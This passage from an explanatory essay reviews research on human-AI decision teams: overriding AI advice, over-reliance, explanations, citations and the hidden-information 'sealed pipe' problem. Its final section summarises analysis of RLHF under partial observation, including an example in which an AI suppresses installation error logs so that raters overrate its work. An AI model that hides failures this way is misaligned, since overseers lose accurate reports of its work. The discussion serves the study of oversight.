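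Only the three successful groups were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Because the seven studies used different tasks and clinicians, they can't show whether people were worse at correcting the AI because it was more accurate than they were, or because they knew less about those cases.

### What choosing between two answers can achieve

A user who accepts or overrides a recommendation is choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that this choice can never beat the better of the two answers on any given case. Because the final answer is one of the two, its error cannot be smaller than the smaller of their errors. This holds for every case, so the average error cannot be lower than the average of those smaller errors.

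The theorem allows a team to be more accurate on average than either of its members. In Hemmer and colleagues' 25 invented cases, someone who always chose the better answer would make 5 errors, against 13 for the AI and 15 for the person. The theorem implies only that no way of choosing between their answers could result in fewer than 5 errors.

Ferrario therefore sets a stricter standard than the usual definition of complementarity, which compares averages. He argues that it is useful in fields such as medicine, where each case matters. For example, suppose a user's errors on two cases are 0 and 4, the AI's are 4 and 0, and the team's are 1 and 1. The team's average error is half that of the user or the AI alone, but on each case either the user or the AI was exactly right and the team was not.

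The limit also depends on the kind of answer. When the answer is a number, people can combine estimates as well as choose between them. If a buyer values a $300,000 house at $330,000 and the AI's estimate is $280,000, the average of $305,000 is closer to the true value than either. With a yes-or-no decision, people can only choose one of the two answers.

Probabilities are harder to combine. Suppose a pipe is failing, and the operator puts the chance of failure at 80 per cent while the AI puts it at 70 per cent. Ferrario shows that no compromise between the two figures can be more accurate than the operator's, because any figure below 80 per cent is further from the truth. To do better, the team would have to go above 80 per cent. That makes sense if each started from even odds and has separate evidence, because their odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 then multiply to 28 to 3, or about 90 per cent.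 If they have the same evidence, going to 90 per cent would count it twice.

The theorem gives an upper limit, which may be far above anything the user can reach. If the operator at the sealed pipe guessed by tossing a coin, the guess would be right in half of the cases where the AI was wrong. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who always chose the better of the two answers would therefore be right 95 per cent of the time. But nobody could make those choices without already knowing the state of the pipe.

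### What experiments have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that predate the current generation of models. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than the person alone when the person was. We would expect this from the override formula, since a more accurate AI is harder to improve on.

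Their 2026 analysis of experiments with generative AI put the average shortfall at 0.35. The two analyses cover different tasks and systems, so the larger figure is not evidence that teams have become worse. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) conclude from recent meta-analyses that teams can do better than either the person or the AI alone, but only when people understand when to rely on the AI.

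An average can also hide large effects in particular cases. Morey, Rayo and Woods studied such effects in nursing in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), and they describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). About 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

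Participants were 53 to 67 per cent better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. For example, if nurses without AI rated emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4, a fall of 100 per cent would remove the 3-point gap. A fall of 120 per cent would reverse it, so that nurses worried slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

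Misleading AI predictions led nurses to misjudge some cases that nurses working alone found easy, although in principle the nurses and the AI could have covered for each other. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than predictions. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were wrong, and that the AI changed how they assessed the patients. Participants did not seem to have become lazy or deliberately handed over the decision.

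These results are for the best and worst predictions, so they don't show the effect of using such a system for a year, which would depend on how often it was misleading. If every prediction were as good or as bad as these extremes, then by a rough calculation the average effect would turn negative once somewhere between 31 and 41 per cent of predictions were misleading. A hospital might reject a system that was misleading far less often than that, because a patient can die when an emergency is missed. Morey argues in Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that, since no algorithm is perfect, people and AI together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly.

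Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of problems in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their 1,886 questions tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, the reading of long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 people without special expertise answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. On the main test set of 952 questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time and the model's answer 68.9 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, which left little room to improve on the model. The best rule for choosing between the two answers was right 69.3 per cent of the time, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

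For questions on which the model had low confidence, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 such test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7 per cent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the minority of questions that the model had answered correctly.

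The model's answers helped when they made checking easier, for example by pointing to a claim that people could look for in a long text. Wrong answers could distract people from careful reasoning, especially when the task was tedious. People also tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two gains as over-reliance. Their result is milder than the one for nurses, because people did not become less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Their accuracy may have had little room to fall, since they answered fewer than a third of all these questions correctly without help. Some may have accepted a wrong answer to a question they would have got wrong anyway. Also, one statistically significant gain and one non-significant gain do not by themselves prove that the two differ.

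### How close these experiments come to the sealed pipe

Participants in all of these experiments had the basic evidence: the nurses had the patients' data, the clinicians had the images or recordings, and the people in Xu and colleagues' study had the original questions. They found checking hard because it took skill, time or knowledge they lacked, or because the AI's answer changed how they looked at the evidence. The same was true of the radiologists in the INSEAD experiment, who neglected the patients' histories.

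Two experiments described earlier did withhold evidence. The Mars landing study withheld it from some participants, and Zercher and colleagues' study withheld it from the teammates of the partly informed chatbot. Neither measured how often people with no relevant evidence override an accurate AI, so neither provides a value of *f* for the operator at the sealed pipe.

The baseline matters when applying the other results to the operator, who has no evidence of his own. A misleading AI could make the nurses much worse than they were alone because they were good at some of the cases. The operator is only guessing, so even a mediocre AI will probably improve his decisions. His loss is how far he falls short of what the AI would achieve alone, and it grows in proportion to how often he overrides it.

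### Users who could check and stopped

People may also do worse because they stop looking at evidence available to them. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, begins with a simple model of this choice. A recruiter can spend time and effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good, or she can rely on the AI's signal. She checks only when the signal leaves enough doubt to make the effort worthwhile.

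Suppose the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the value of a right decision, so she checks only when the chance of being wrong is above 10 per cent. If the AI's signal implies an 85 per cent chance that the candidate is good, she checks and decides correctly. If a better AI raises the figure to 92 per cent, she accepts without checking and is wrong 8 per cent of the time. The better AI has made her decisions less accurate, although she may be happy to have saved the effort. In the model, she is always right when the AI is useless, because she always checks, and when the AI is perfect, but her accuracy is lower in between.

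Dell'Acqua tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each evaluated 44 job applications, the first 12 for practice, and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, whose mathematics test supplied the ground truth. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time. Those with an AI knew in advance how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

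Recruiters had to click to open each section of a résumé, so Dell'Acqua could observe how much they checked. Those with the 85 per cent accurate AI spent less time on each application, opened fewer sections and followed the AI's recommendations more often than those with the 75 per cent accurate AI. Their decisions were slightly less accurate, but this difference was statistically significant only on a measure that gave more credit for confident right answers.

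The paper gives its main results as differences from the group without AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, used them to estimate how often each group was right:

| | AI alone | Recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Both groups with an AI did better than the recruiters without one. But those with the better AI did more than 10 percentage points worse than if they had simply accepted its advice. The override formula gives about the same loss for rejecting 15 per cent of its recommendations at random.

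Collins argues that these recruiters overrode the AI too often. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85 per cent of the time. Reduced effort can explain why they corrected few of the AI's errors, but they could fall below its accuracy only by rejecting correct recommendations. They probably did worse because they still overrode the AI after reading less of a résumé, which left them with less evidence for doing so.

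Dell'Acqua also reports that when recruiters followed the better AI more often, their performance fell. But that analysis compares recruiters assigned to the two imperfect AIs, and the assignment changed their effort as well as their willingness to follow, so we can't conclude that following the better AI was a mistake. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker AI, where their independence was useful, but worse with the better and perfect AIs.

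Collins doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate. It was barely statistically significant, even on the more favorable measure. The instructions also said that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to those words more than to the stated accuracy. He is more confident in the results on time and effort.

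The recruiters can read the résumés, so their employer could try larger bonuses, a more engaging task or warnings about likely errors. The same measures could do harm at the sealed pipe, because the operator has nothing to inspect. If a larger bonus for catching errors leads him to override the AI more often, accuracy will fall.

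## Does showing users the AI's inputs or its reasons let them catch errors?

The plant could show the operator at the sealed pipe the pressure readings that the AI used, or have the AI explain why it recommends shutting the valve. If the AI recommends a shutdown even though the readings are normal, an operator who sees them and knows what pressure is normal can catch the mistake. An accurate explanation might also reveal it. But neither the readings nor the explanation would reveal that the sensor had drifted, as with the control-room dial described earlier.

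The display also shows more than anyone can read in a minute, because the AI monitors several hundred sensors. An explanation can pick out the few that matter most, but then the operator has to trust the AI's selection as well as its recommendation.

### The Mars landing experiments

In the Mars landing study described earlier, Srivastava and colleagues had 90 people work with an AI that was always right and another 90 with one that was right 60 per cent of the time. After some practice rounds, each person decided ten times whether to land the probe or abort.

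Some participants received no information about the environment. Others saw the facts about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry on three screens. The rest saw the same screens and also had to answer a question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Everyone then looked at six charts of the proposed trajectory, made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

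When the AI was always right, people without the environmental information made the same first decision as the AI about 60 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 95 per cent for people who had it. After seeing the AI's recommendation, all the groups agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time. The information had improved people's own judgment, but people without it did just as well by following the AI.

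With the less accurate AI, the information did not significantly change how often people agreed with it across all ten decisions. Overall agreement is a poor measure because better-informed users should agree more often with correct recommendations and less often with wrong ones, and the two changes can cancel out. When the AI was wrong, the information significantly reduced agreement (p = 0.0006), but the best-informed participants still agreed with about 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

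The participants without environmental information were much better able to check the AI than the operator at the sealed pipe. They saw all six charts, shaded to mark safe, risky and dangerous values, so they always had some evidence of their own. The researchers had also made the AI's errors detectable for novices. The errors occurred only in certain weather, which one of the screens showed.

People who saw the screens also learned whether the AI rated the conditions safe, and that rating was always correct. If the AI rated the conditions risky but recommended landing, they could notice the mismatch without knowing anything about dust storms. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the rating rather than from the facts.

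### Facts compared with explanations

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the effects of environmental information and explanations, using the same task and the 60 per cent accurate AI. New participants saw an explanation with each recommendation, either alone or with the environmental information. The researchers reused data from the earlier experiments for the other two conditions, for a total of 180 people.

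Each explanation was a single sentence that cited two or three of the charts, saying, for example, that the heating looked risky and the landing figures looked bad. The explanation always supported the recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, the cited charts were ambiguous or contradicted it, so a participant who looked at them again might notice the error.

Participants given neither environmental information nor explanations made the right final decision about 70 per cent of the time. Those given either aid or both were right about 80 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the aids. But participants given only explanations changed their decisions to match the AI slightly more often than those given environmental information.

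That last difference is weak evidence against explanations. The statistical test compared all four conditions together, so it does not show that explanations in particular increased deference. The researchers also reused earlier data, so they did not randomly assign people to receive either the environmental information or the explanations, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

If people with these aids were right 80 per cent of the time and accepted 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations, the override formula implies that they rejected about 7 per cent of the right ones. They were then about nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Overriding at these rates improved on an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time, but it would only match the accuracy of one that was right 90 per cent of the time.

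### Explanations that people can check

The explanations probably helped because participants could compare them with the charts. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. One of its examples is a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, the user must solve it herself or trust the AI blindly. If the AI also draws the path, she can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall.

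When a user can check every answer this easily, even a poor AI is useful. She can accept its answer when it is right and otherwise solve the problem herself, which gives an accuracy of

p + (1 − p)h,

where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is her own, assuming that she does equally well on the problems the AI gets wrong. In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right only 10 per cent of the time and the user 80 per cent. Together they reach 82 per cent.

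Few explanations are this easy to check. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. Those phrases may praise the special effects, while the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights make the wrong answer look plausible, and the user can find the mistake only by reading the whole review. Explanations can also lead users to reject a right answer, because the AI may have reached it for a bad reason. Even in the maze, there may be another way out when the path shown crosses a wall.

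Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Most of the explanations that did not allow verification were also of one kind, showing which features had influenced the AI, so the tasks and explanations differed in other ways too.

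Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested an aid that they had designed for verification. Sixty-nine physicians diagnosed chest X-rays. With some of the AI's diagnoses, they could see four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as examples of the same condition, and compare them with the patient's. With others, they saw a map of the areas that had influenced the AI, or no explanation at all. The physicians were right this often:

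| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The example X-rays did not help physicians catch the AI's errors. One possible reason is that they illustrated only the AI's diagnosis, so a physician who received a wrong diagnosis saw four examples of the wrong disease and none of the right one. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem in which a user must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. They predict that showing the path to one exit will not help much, but that showing the shortest path to each exit will. Evidence for competing answers might therefore help more than evidence for only one. A debate between AIs could also supply such evidence.

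The X-ray experiment is not a strong test, however. Each physician saw only about one wrong diagnosis with each kind of aid, and the cases were hard even without an AI.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that verifiability is what makes an explanation useful. They start from an ideal decision maker who makes the best possible use of whatever she knows. Let *X* be the AI's inputs, *Y* its recommendation and *Z* an explanation computed from the two. If *R* is the ideal decision maker's expected score, then

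R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y).

The explanation adds no information, because everything in it already follows from the inputs and the recommendation. If it helps real people, it must help them use information that they had in front of them but missed. They can use that information without checking the answer. For example, a doctor who sees signs that the AI is unreliable could rely more on what she knows about the patient.

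Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help people verify the AI's answer, so much of the benefit probably came from something else. In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations raised accuracy by more than about one point. People could already get most of the relevant information from the text.

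These results weaken the claim that explanations help only by letting people verify the AI's recommendation. They do not show that other explanations help people catch errors, because accuracy can also rise when people follow a good AI more often.

### When the user has only the explanation

The user can check a path through a maze only because she can see the maze, whereas the operator at the sealed pipe cannot see what the AI's explanation describes. Suppose the AI explains that the pressure has dropped by 12 per cent in ten minutes and that such a drop usually comes before a rupture. The operator may know enough about pipes to judge whether a drop like that is dangerous, but he cannot tell whether it happened. He could catch an error in the reasoning but not in the readings. Fok and Weld note that verification requires knowledge of the task, and that groups recognize a right answer only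 if they have sufficient information.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this situation. In it, 162 people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The researchers had made about 30 per cent of the answers wrong but plausible. One group had the full articles, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program had selected as most relevant to each answer, and the last saw only a language model's explanation. That model had access to the article and was supposed to justify the answer.

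| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

(The last two rows are calculations from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, and the times cover correct judgments only.)

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who had only the explanation missed about 60 per cent of the errors. They were as confident in their judgments as the other groups. The 40 per cent they caught may overstate how much an explanation helps, because the language model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead of justifying it. On the other hand, the instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, which gave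 people a reason to trust the explanations.

Which group does best depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 95 per cent of the answers had been right and people had behaved in the same way, those with the full article would have been correct about 90 per cent of the time, those with the paragraphs 84 per cent and those with the explanation 95 per cent. The explanation group would have done best because it rejected so few right answers. But it would still have missed most of the errors, which matters if a single error can injure someone.

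An explanation can still give the operator information that the recommendation does not. Guo and colleagues proved their result for people who already have the AI's inputs, and he doesn't have them. Suppose the AI's explanation is that its recommendation is based mainly on sensor 14, and he remembers that sensor 14 gave false readings last month. He now has a reason to doubt the recommendation, even though he can't verify it. This works only if he has some relevant knowledge of his own and the explanation is true.

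The accuracy of the explanation matters more for the operator than for the person with the maze, because the operator can't check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation describes how the AI actually reached its answer, as long as the user can check the answer. If the drawn path leads to the exit, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. But if the explanation mentions sensor 14 and the AI really relied on another sensor, the operator will be misled.

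Blind people who use AI to describe images have a similar problem, since they cannot compare the description with the picture. According to *Misfitting With AI* (2024), earlier research found that some of them test the AI on images whose contents they already know. The plant's operator could likewise test its AI on pipes that have a gauge. These tests would give some idea of how often to expect mistakes, but they would not show whether the AI is right about a new image or the sealed pipe.

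### Giving the user a part in the recommendation

Users may also feel better able to judge a recommendation if they have helped to produce it. In the bird experiment described earlier, Gomez and colleagues asked 28 people to name 24 birds with the help of an AI that named 15 of them correctly. In a test beforehand, the participants had named fewer than one in five birds correctly.

For a third of the pictures, participants only asked for the AI's answer. For another third, they first described features of the bird, such as its wing color. For the rest, the AI suggested which features to describe. Participants agreed with the AI in 76 of 224 cases when they only asked for its answer, in 112 when they described the bird, and in 108 when the AI guided the description. They also decided faster, and three-quarters of them preferred the guided version.

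Participants did not know that the AI ignored their descriptions. The researchers had fixed its answers in advance, so the descriptions could not have made those answers any better. Nor did the exercise enable people to tell right answers from wrong ones:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| User describes the bird | 71 of 140 (51%) | 41 of 84 (49%) |
| AI guides the description | 66 of 140 (47%) | 42 of 84 (50%) |

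In the override formula, *f* and *d* were almost equal, as they are for the operator at the sealed pipe. An AI that actually used the descriptions might have become more accurate, but the experiment did not test this. It does show that people can gain confidence from taking part even when their contribution has no effect.

### Citations and source links

A language model can also link to the sources for its answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) notes that most leading closed models now do this. A citation lets the user look up the evidence herself, which gives her more to check than an explanation does but less than the AI's full inputs would.

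Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model. Its answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without source links. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

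People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A user can detect a contradiction without outside evidence, so looking for contradictions could help even the operator at the sealed pipe. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and a consistent explanation can still be false.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and suggests that the links may have helped mainly because the sources looked credible. But if credibility were the whole explanation, links should also have increased reliance on wrong answers, unless the sources for those answers looked less credible. Some of the people who clicked probably found errors.

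Links can also make an answer look better supported than it is. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted an answer significantly more when it came with citations. Users who never open the citations place this extra trust in the answer without knowing whether the sources support it.

One remedy is to make the evidence easier to reach, as Warren and colleagues did by putting it in the window where people were working. Their 208 participants evaluated an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open two documents that the AI had used for each verdict. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants in every condition rated the documents as the most useful source of information, but those who had an explanation used the documents less and turned to them mainly when the explanation seemed inadequate or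 flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents.

People can strongly prefer evidence when they have time to read it. In an early trial of the experiment, the researchers asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Several people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and allowed five minutes per claim. In a job with many decisions and little time, users may be more inclined to settle for the explanation.

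The experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests that selected passages can save time without making people miss more errors, but the passages must contain what the user needs to check the answer. People who saw three paragraphs accepted only 65 per cent of the answers, although 70 per cent were right. They were most cautious about answers that summarized or combined several facts. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected these answers when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm them.

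*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring directly whether a model's justifications help people distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It finds that helping people do this better requires suitable information from outside the model. For a question about history, that could be an encyclopedia article. For the sealed pipe, the AI could cite an engineering manual to support its claim that a 12 per cent drop in pressure is dangerous, and the operator could look up the page if he had time. But the manual doesn't give the pressure in this pipe today, and a link to the sensor log would only show him the AI's own readings.

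## Will the AI tell the user what she cannot see?

The operator can learn about the sealed pipe only from the AI. The AI might have a reading that points to danger and still recommend leaving the valve open without mentioning the reading. This can happen even when the AI's goals match the operator's exactly, because giving a warning has some downside and may have no effect. The omission is more likely if training has taught the AI to make its work look good.

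### A robot that knows a shelf is failing

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an AI that shares its supervisor's goal. In the main example, a floor operator with no background in robotics supervises a warehouse robot that picks items from shelves. The robot is about to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will topple the stack. The operator cannot see this from the floor.

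The robot can either carry out the grasp at once or ask the operator to review it first. She can stop the grasp only if the robot asks. The robot lacks information too, since it does not know how much this operator minds an accident.

The operator's values, and the chances of each outcome, are as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is failing | Chance if the shelf is sound |
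|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick, some instability later | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Pick is 30 per cent faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |

On average, the grasp is therefore worth −840 if the shelf is failing (0.7 × (−1,000) + 0.2 × (−700)) and +430 if it is sound (0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200). Stopping the grasp is worth 0.

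The operator starts out believing that there is a 30 per cent chance that the grasp is hazardous. For her, its expected value is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49,

so she would let it go ahead. If she puts the chance of a hazard at *q*, the expected value is 430(1 − *q*) − 840*q*, which reaches zero at *q* = 430/1,270, or about 0.34. She will stop the grasp only if she thinks the chance of a hazard is higher than that.

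Suppose the robot asks for a review, and she treats the request as routine. Her estimate stays at 30 per cent, and she approves the grasp. The team loses 100 from the interruption, so a robot that foresees her answer has no reason to ask. It goes ahead, and the stack probably topples. An accident is therefore likely even though she and the robot have the same goal and the robot has the information about the bracket.

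The request works if the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is failing. The operator then learns from the request that the grasp is hazardous. The grasp's expected value drops from +49 to −840, so she stops it.

The value of this understanding also depends on the robot's uncertainty about the operator. The robot assigns a 50 per cent chance to her having the values in the table, and a 50 per cent chance to her wanting the grasp to go ahead even with a failing shelf. When the shelf is failing, each request loses the team 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of saving it 840, for an average gain of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. The shelf is failing in 30 per cent of cases, so the team gains an average of 0.30 × 320 = 96 per grasp compared with never asking.

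Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator minds an accident is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. This threshold does not depend on her estimate of the hazard. If hazards are rarer, the team still gains from the arrangement, but less.

Her initial estimate matters a great deal when she does not understand that the robot's request is a warning. If she had started at 40 per cent instead of 30, she would have stopped the grasp whenever the robot let her, and the robot would have let her only when the shelf was failing. The avoidable accidents happen when the operator is somewhat too optimistic to intervene on her own judgment and does not know that the request should change that judgment.

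If the robot asked for a review of every grasp, its requests would carry no information about the shelf. The operator would still put the chance that the shelf is failing at 30 per cent and would approve everything, so the team would lose 100 per grasp without any benefit. A moderate number of false alarms does less damage. Suppose the robot always asks when the shelf is failing and also asks in a share *x* of the cases where it is sound. The team loses 100 on each false alarm and, half of the time, another 430 because the operator stops a good grasp. The average loss is 315 per false alarm. By Tong's formulas, the team's gain is then 96 − 220.5*x*, which falls to zero when *x* is about 0.44 and half of all requests are false alarms.

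The robot in the model can only ask for a review. A language model could instead write that the bracket is failing, which is more informative and might remind the operator of something she knows about that shelf. But if she knows nothing about it and cannot look, the sentence should persuade her only if she believes the AI writes such things only when they are true. In Tong's software version of the problem, a chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent. The agent plans to rewrite the login system and finds a hidden flaw that the rewrite will expose, causing logins to fail when many people use the system at once. The executive can read a warning about this but cannot check it.

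### Learning what a warning means

An operator who ignores requests can learn to respond to them over repeated rounds, for example by seeing what happens when the robot goes ahead. If the shelf is failing, the stack topples or the item drops 90 per cent of the time. Neither ever happens with a sound shelf, so an operator who sees either one knows that the grasp is hazardous. Even the mildest outcome, a normal pick with some instability later, is twice as likely with a failing shelf. Seeing it raises her estimate that the grasp is hazardous from 30 to 46 per cent, which is above the threshold of 34. In this example, one hazardous grasp is therefore always enough to make her respond to later requests, but the team loses 840 on average from that grasp.

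Learning takes longer when good and bad situations produce similar outcomes. The expected number of rounds is then roughly *L*/*η*, where *L* is how far the operator's belief has to move, in log odds, and *η* is the average evidence from each round. If she started at 10 per cent and each round supplied 0.1 units of evidence, she would need about 15 hazardous rounds to reach the threshold.

The robot can speed this up by asking even though it expects the operator to approve the grasp this time. In Tong's version, the operator chooses her response before she sees whether the robot has asked, so the first request comes too late to prevent an accident. But it leads her to stop every later grasp. Asking is better than never asking if the chance that she minds an accident is above 100/(840*γ*), where *γ* is the weight the team gives to the next round relative to the present one. If *γ* is 0.9,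 the threshold is about 13 per cent, slightly higher than the 12 per cent when she can respond immediately.

The operator learns about the hazard by either route, and in the model the hazard stays the same from round to round. But neither route accounts for how she learns the robot's rule for asking. The request convinces her in a single round only because she already knows that the robot never asks about safe grasps. A real operator might work this out by noticing that accidents tend to follow the requests she ignores. But if she stops the grasp after every request, she never finds out what would have happened. An operator who shuts the valve after every warning about the sealed pipe has the same problem, unless engineers later open the casing.

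The results depend on several other assumptions:

- The robot and the operator share a single payoff, although the robot does not know exactly how she values each outcome.
- The shelf is either sound or failing, and the robot knows which.
- The operator knows how likely each outcome is in both situations and updates her beliefs correctly.
- Whether the shelf is failing has nothing to do with which kind of operator is on duty.
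- She can only accept or stop the grasp, and only when the robot asks.
- A fixed program proposes the grasps, whatever the robot's sensors show.

The last assumption explains why the robot proposes something it knows is dangerous. If it could choose its own proposals, it might pick from another shelf. At the plant, the AI can base its recommendation on its readings, so a faithful AI would already recommend shutting the valve when they indicate danger. A separate warning matters there mainly when the readings are ambiguous or the AI does not know how the operator weighs an injury against lost production.

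Tong leaves open which policy is best over many rounds and how the results change if one round physically affects the next, for example if a grasp weakens the bracket further.

### When raters see only part of the work

The warehouse robot aims to warn the operator, but whether a real AI does depends on how its developers trained it. In a common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two examples of a model's work and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first model to produce work that the second predicts people will prefer.

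Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what happens when the AI sees everything and the raters see only part of it. If the raters saw everything, enough comparisons would reveal how much they value each possible course of events relative to the others, which is all that training needs to find the best behavior. When they see only part, they must guess at the rest. Training then rewards the AI according to

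G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

where *s* is what actually happened and *o* is the part of it that the raters saw. G(s′) is the true value of a possible course of events s′, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the raters assign to it after seeing *o*. In other words, the AI learns to do what looks best, given what the raters believe about the things they cannot see.

This can go wrong in two ways, which the researchers define relative to the truly best behavior. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI makes raters overestimate its work by more, for example by hiding a failure, which earns it higher ratings. In *overjustification*, the AI makes raters underestimate its work by less, but the work itself gets worse. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning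 the next steps, but uses the whole hour to show how much work it was. The adviser is better informed, but planning would have been a better use of the time.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces behavior that looks better to the raters than the truly best behavior does, that behavior must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

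In one of their examples, an AI has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The raters see only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10 more, and a failed one is worth −5. The AI can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −6, one point worse than an open one, and the CUDA installation works half of the time.

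After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers are in place. It would look exactly the same if the AI had stopped after the drivers and never tried to install CUDA. Suppose raters who see such a log consider the two explanations equally likely. The AI's three options then compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers, the AI | True average value | Average value as raters see it |
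|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| installs CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is the best choice, but training will favor hiding them. A failure totals −4 if the AI shows the error and −5 if it hides it. But when the AI hides the error, the raters see a log with no errors in it and value it at −2, halfway between the 1 point for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure.

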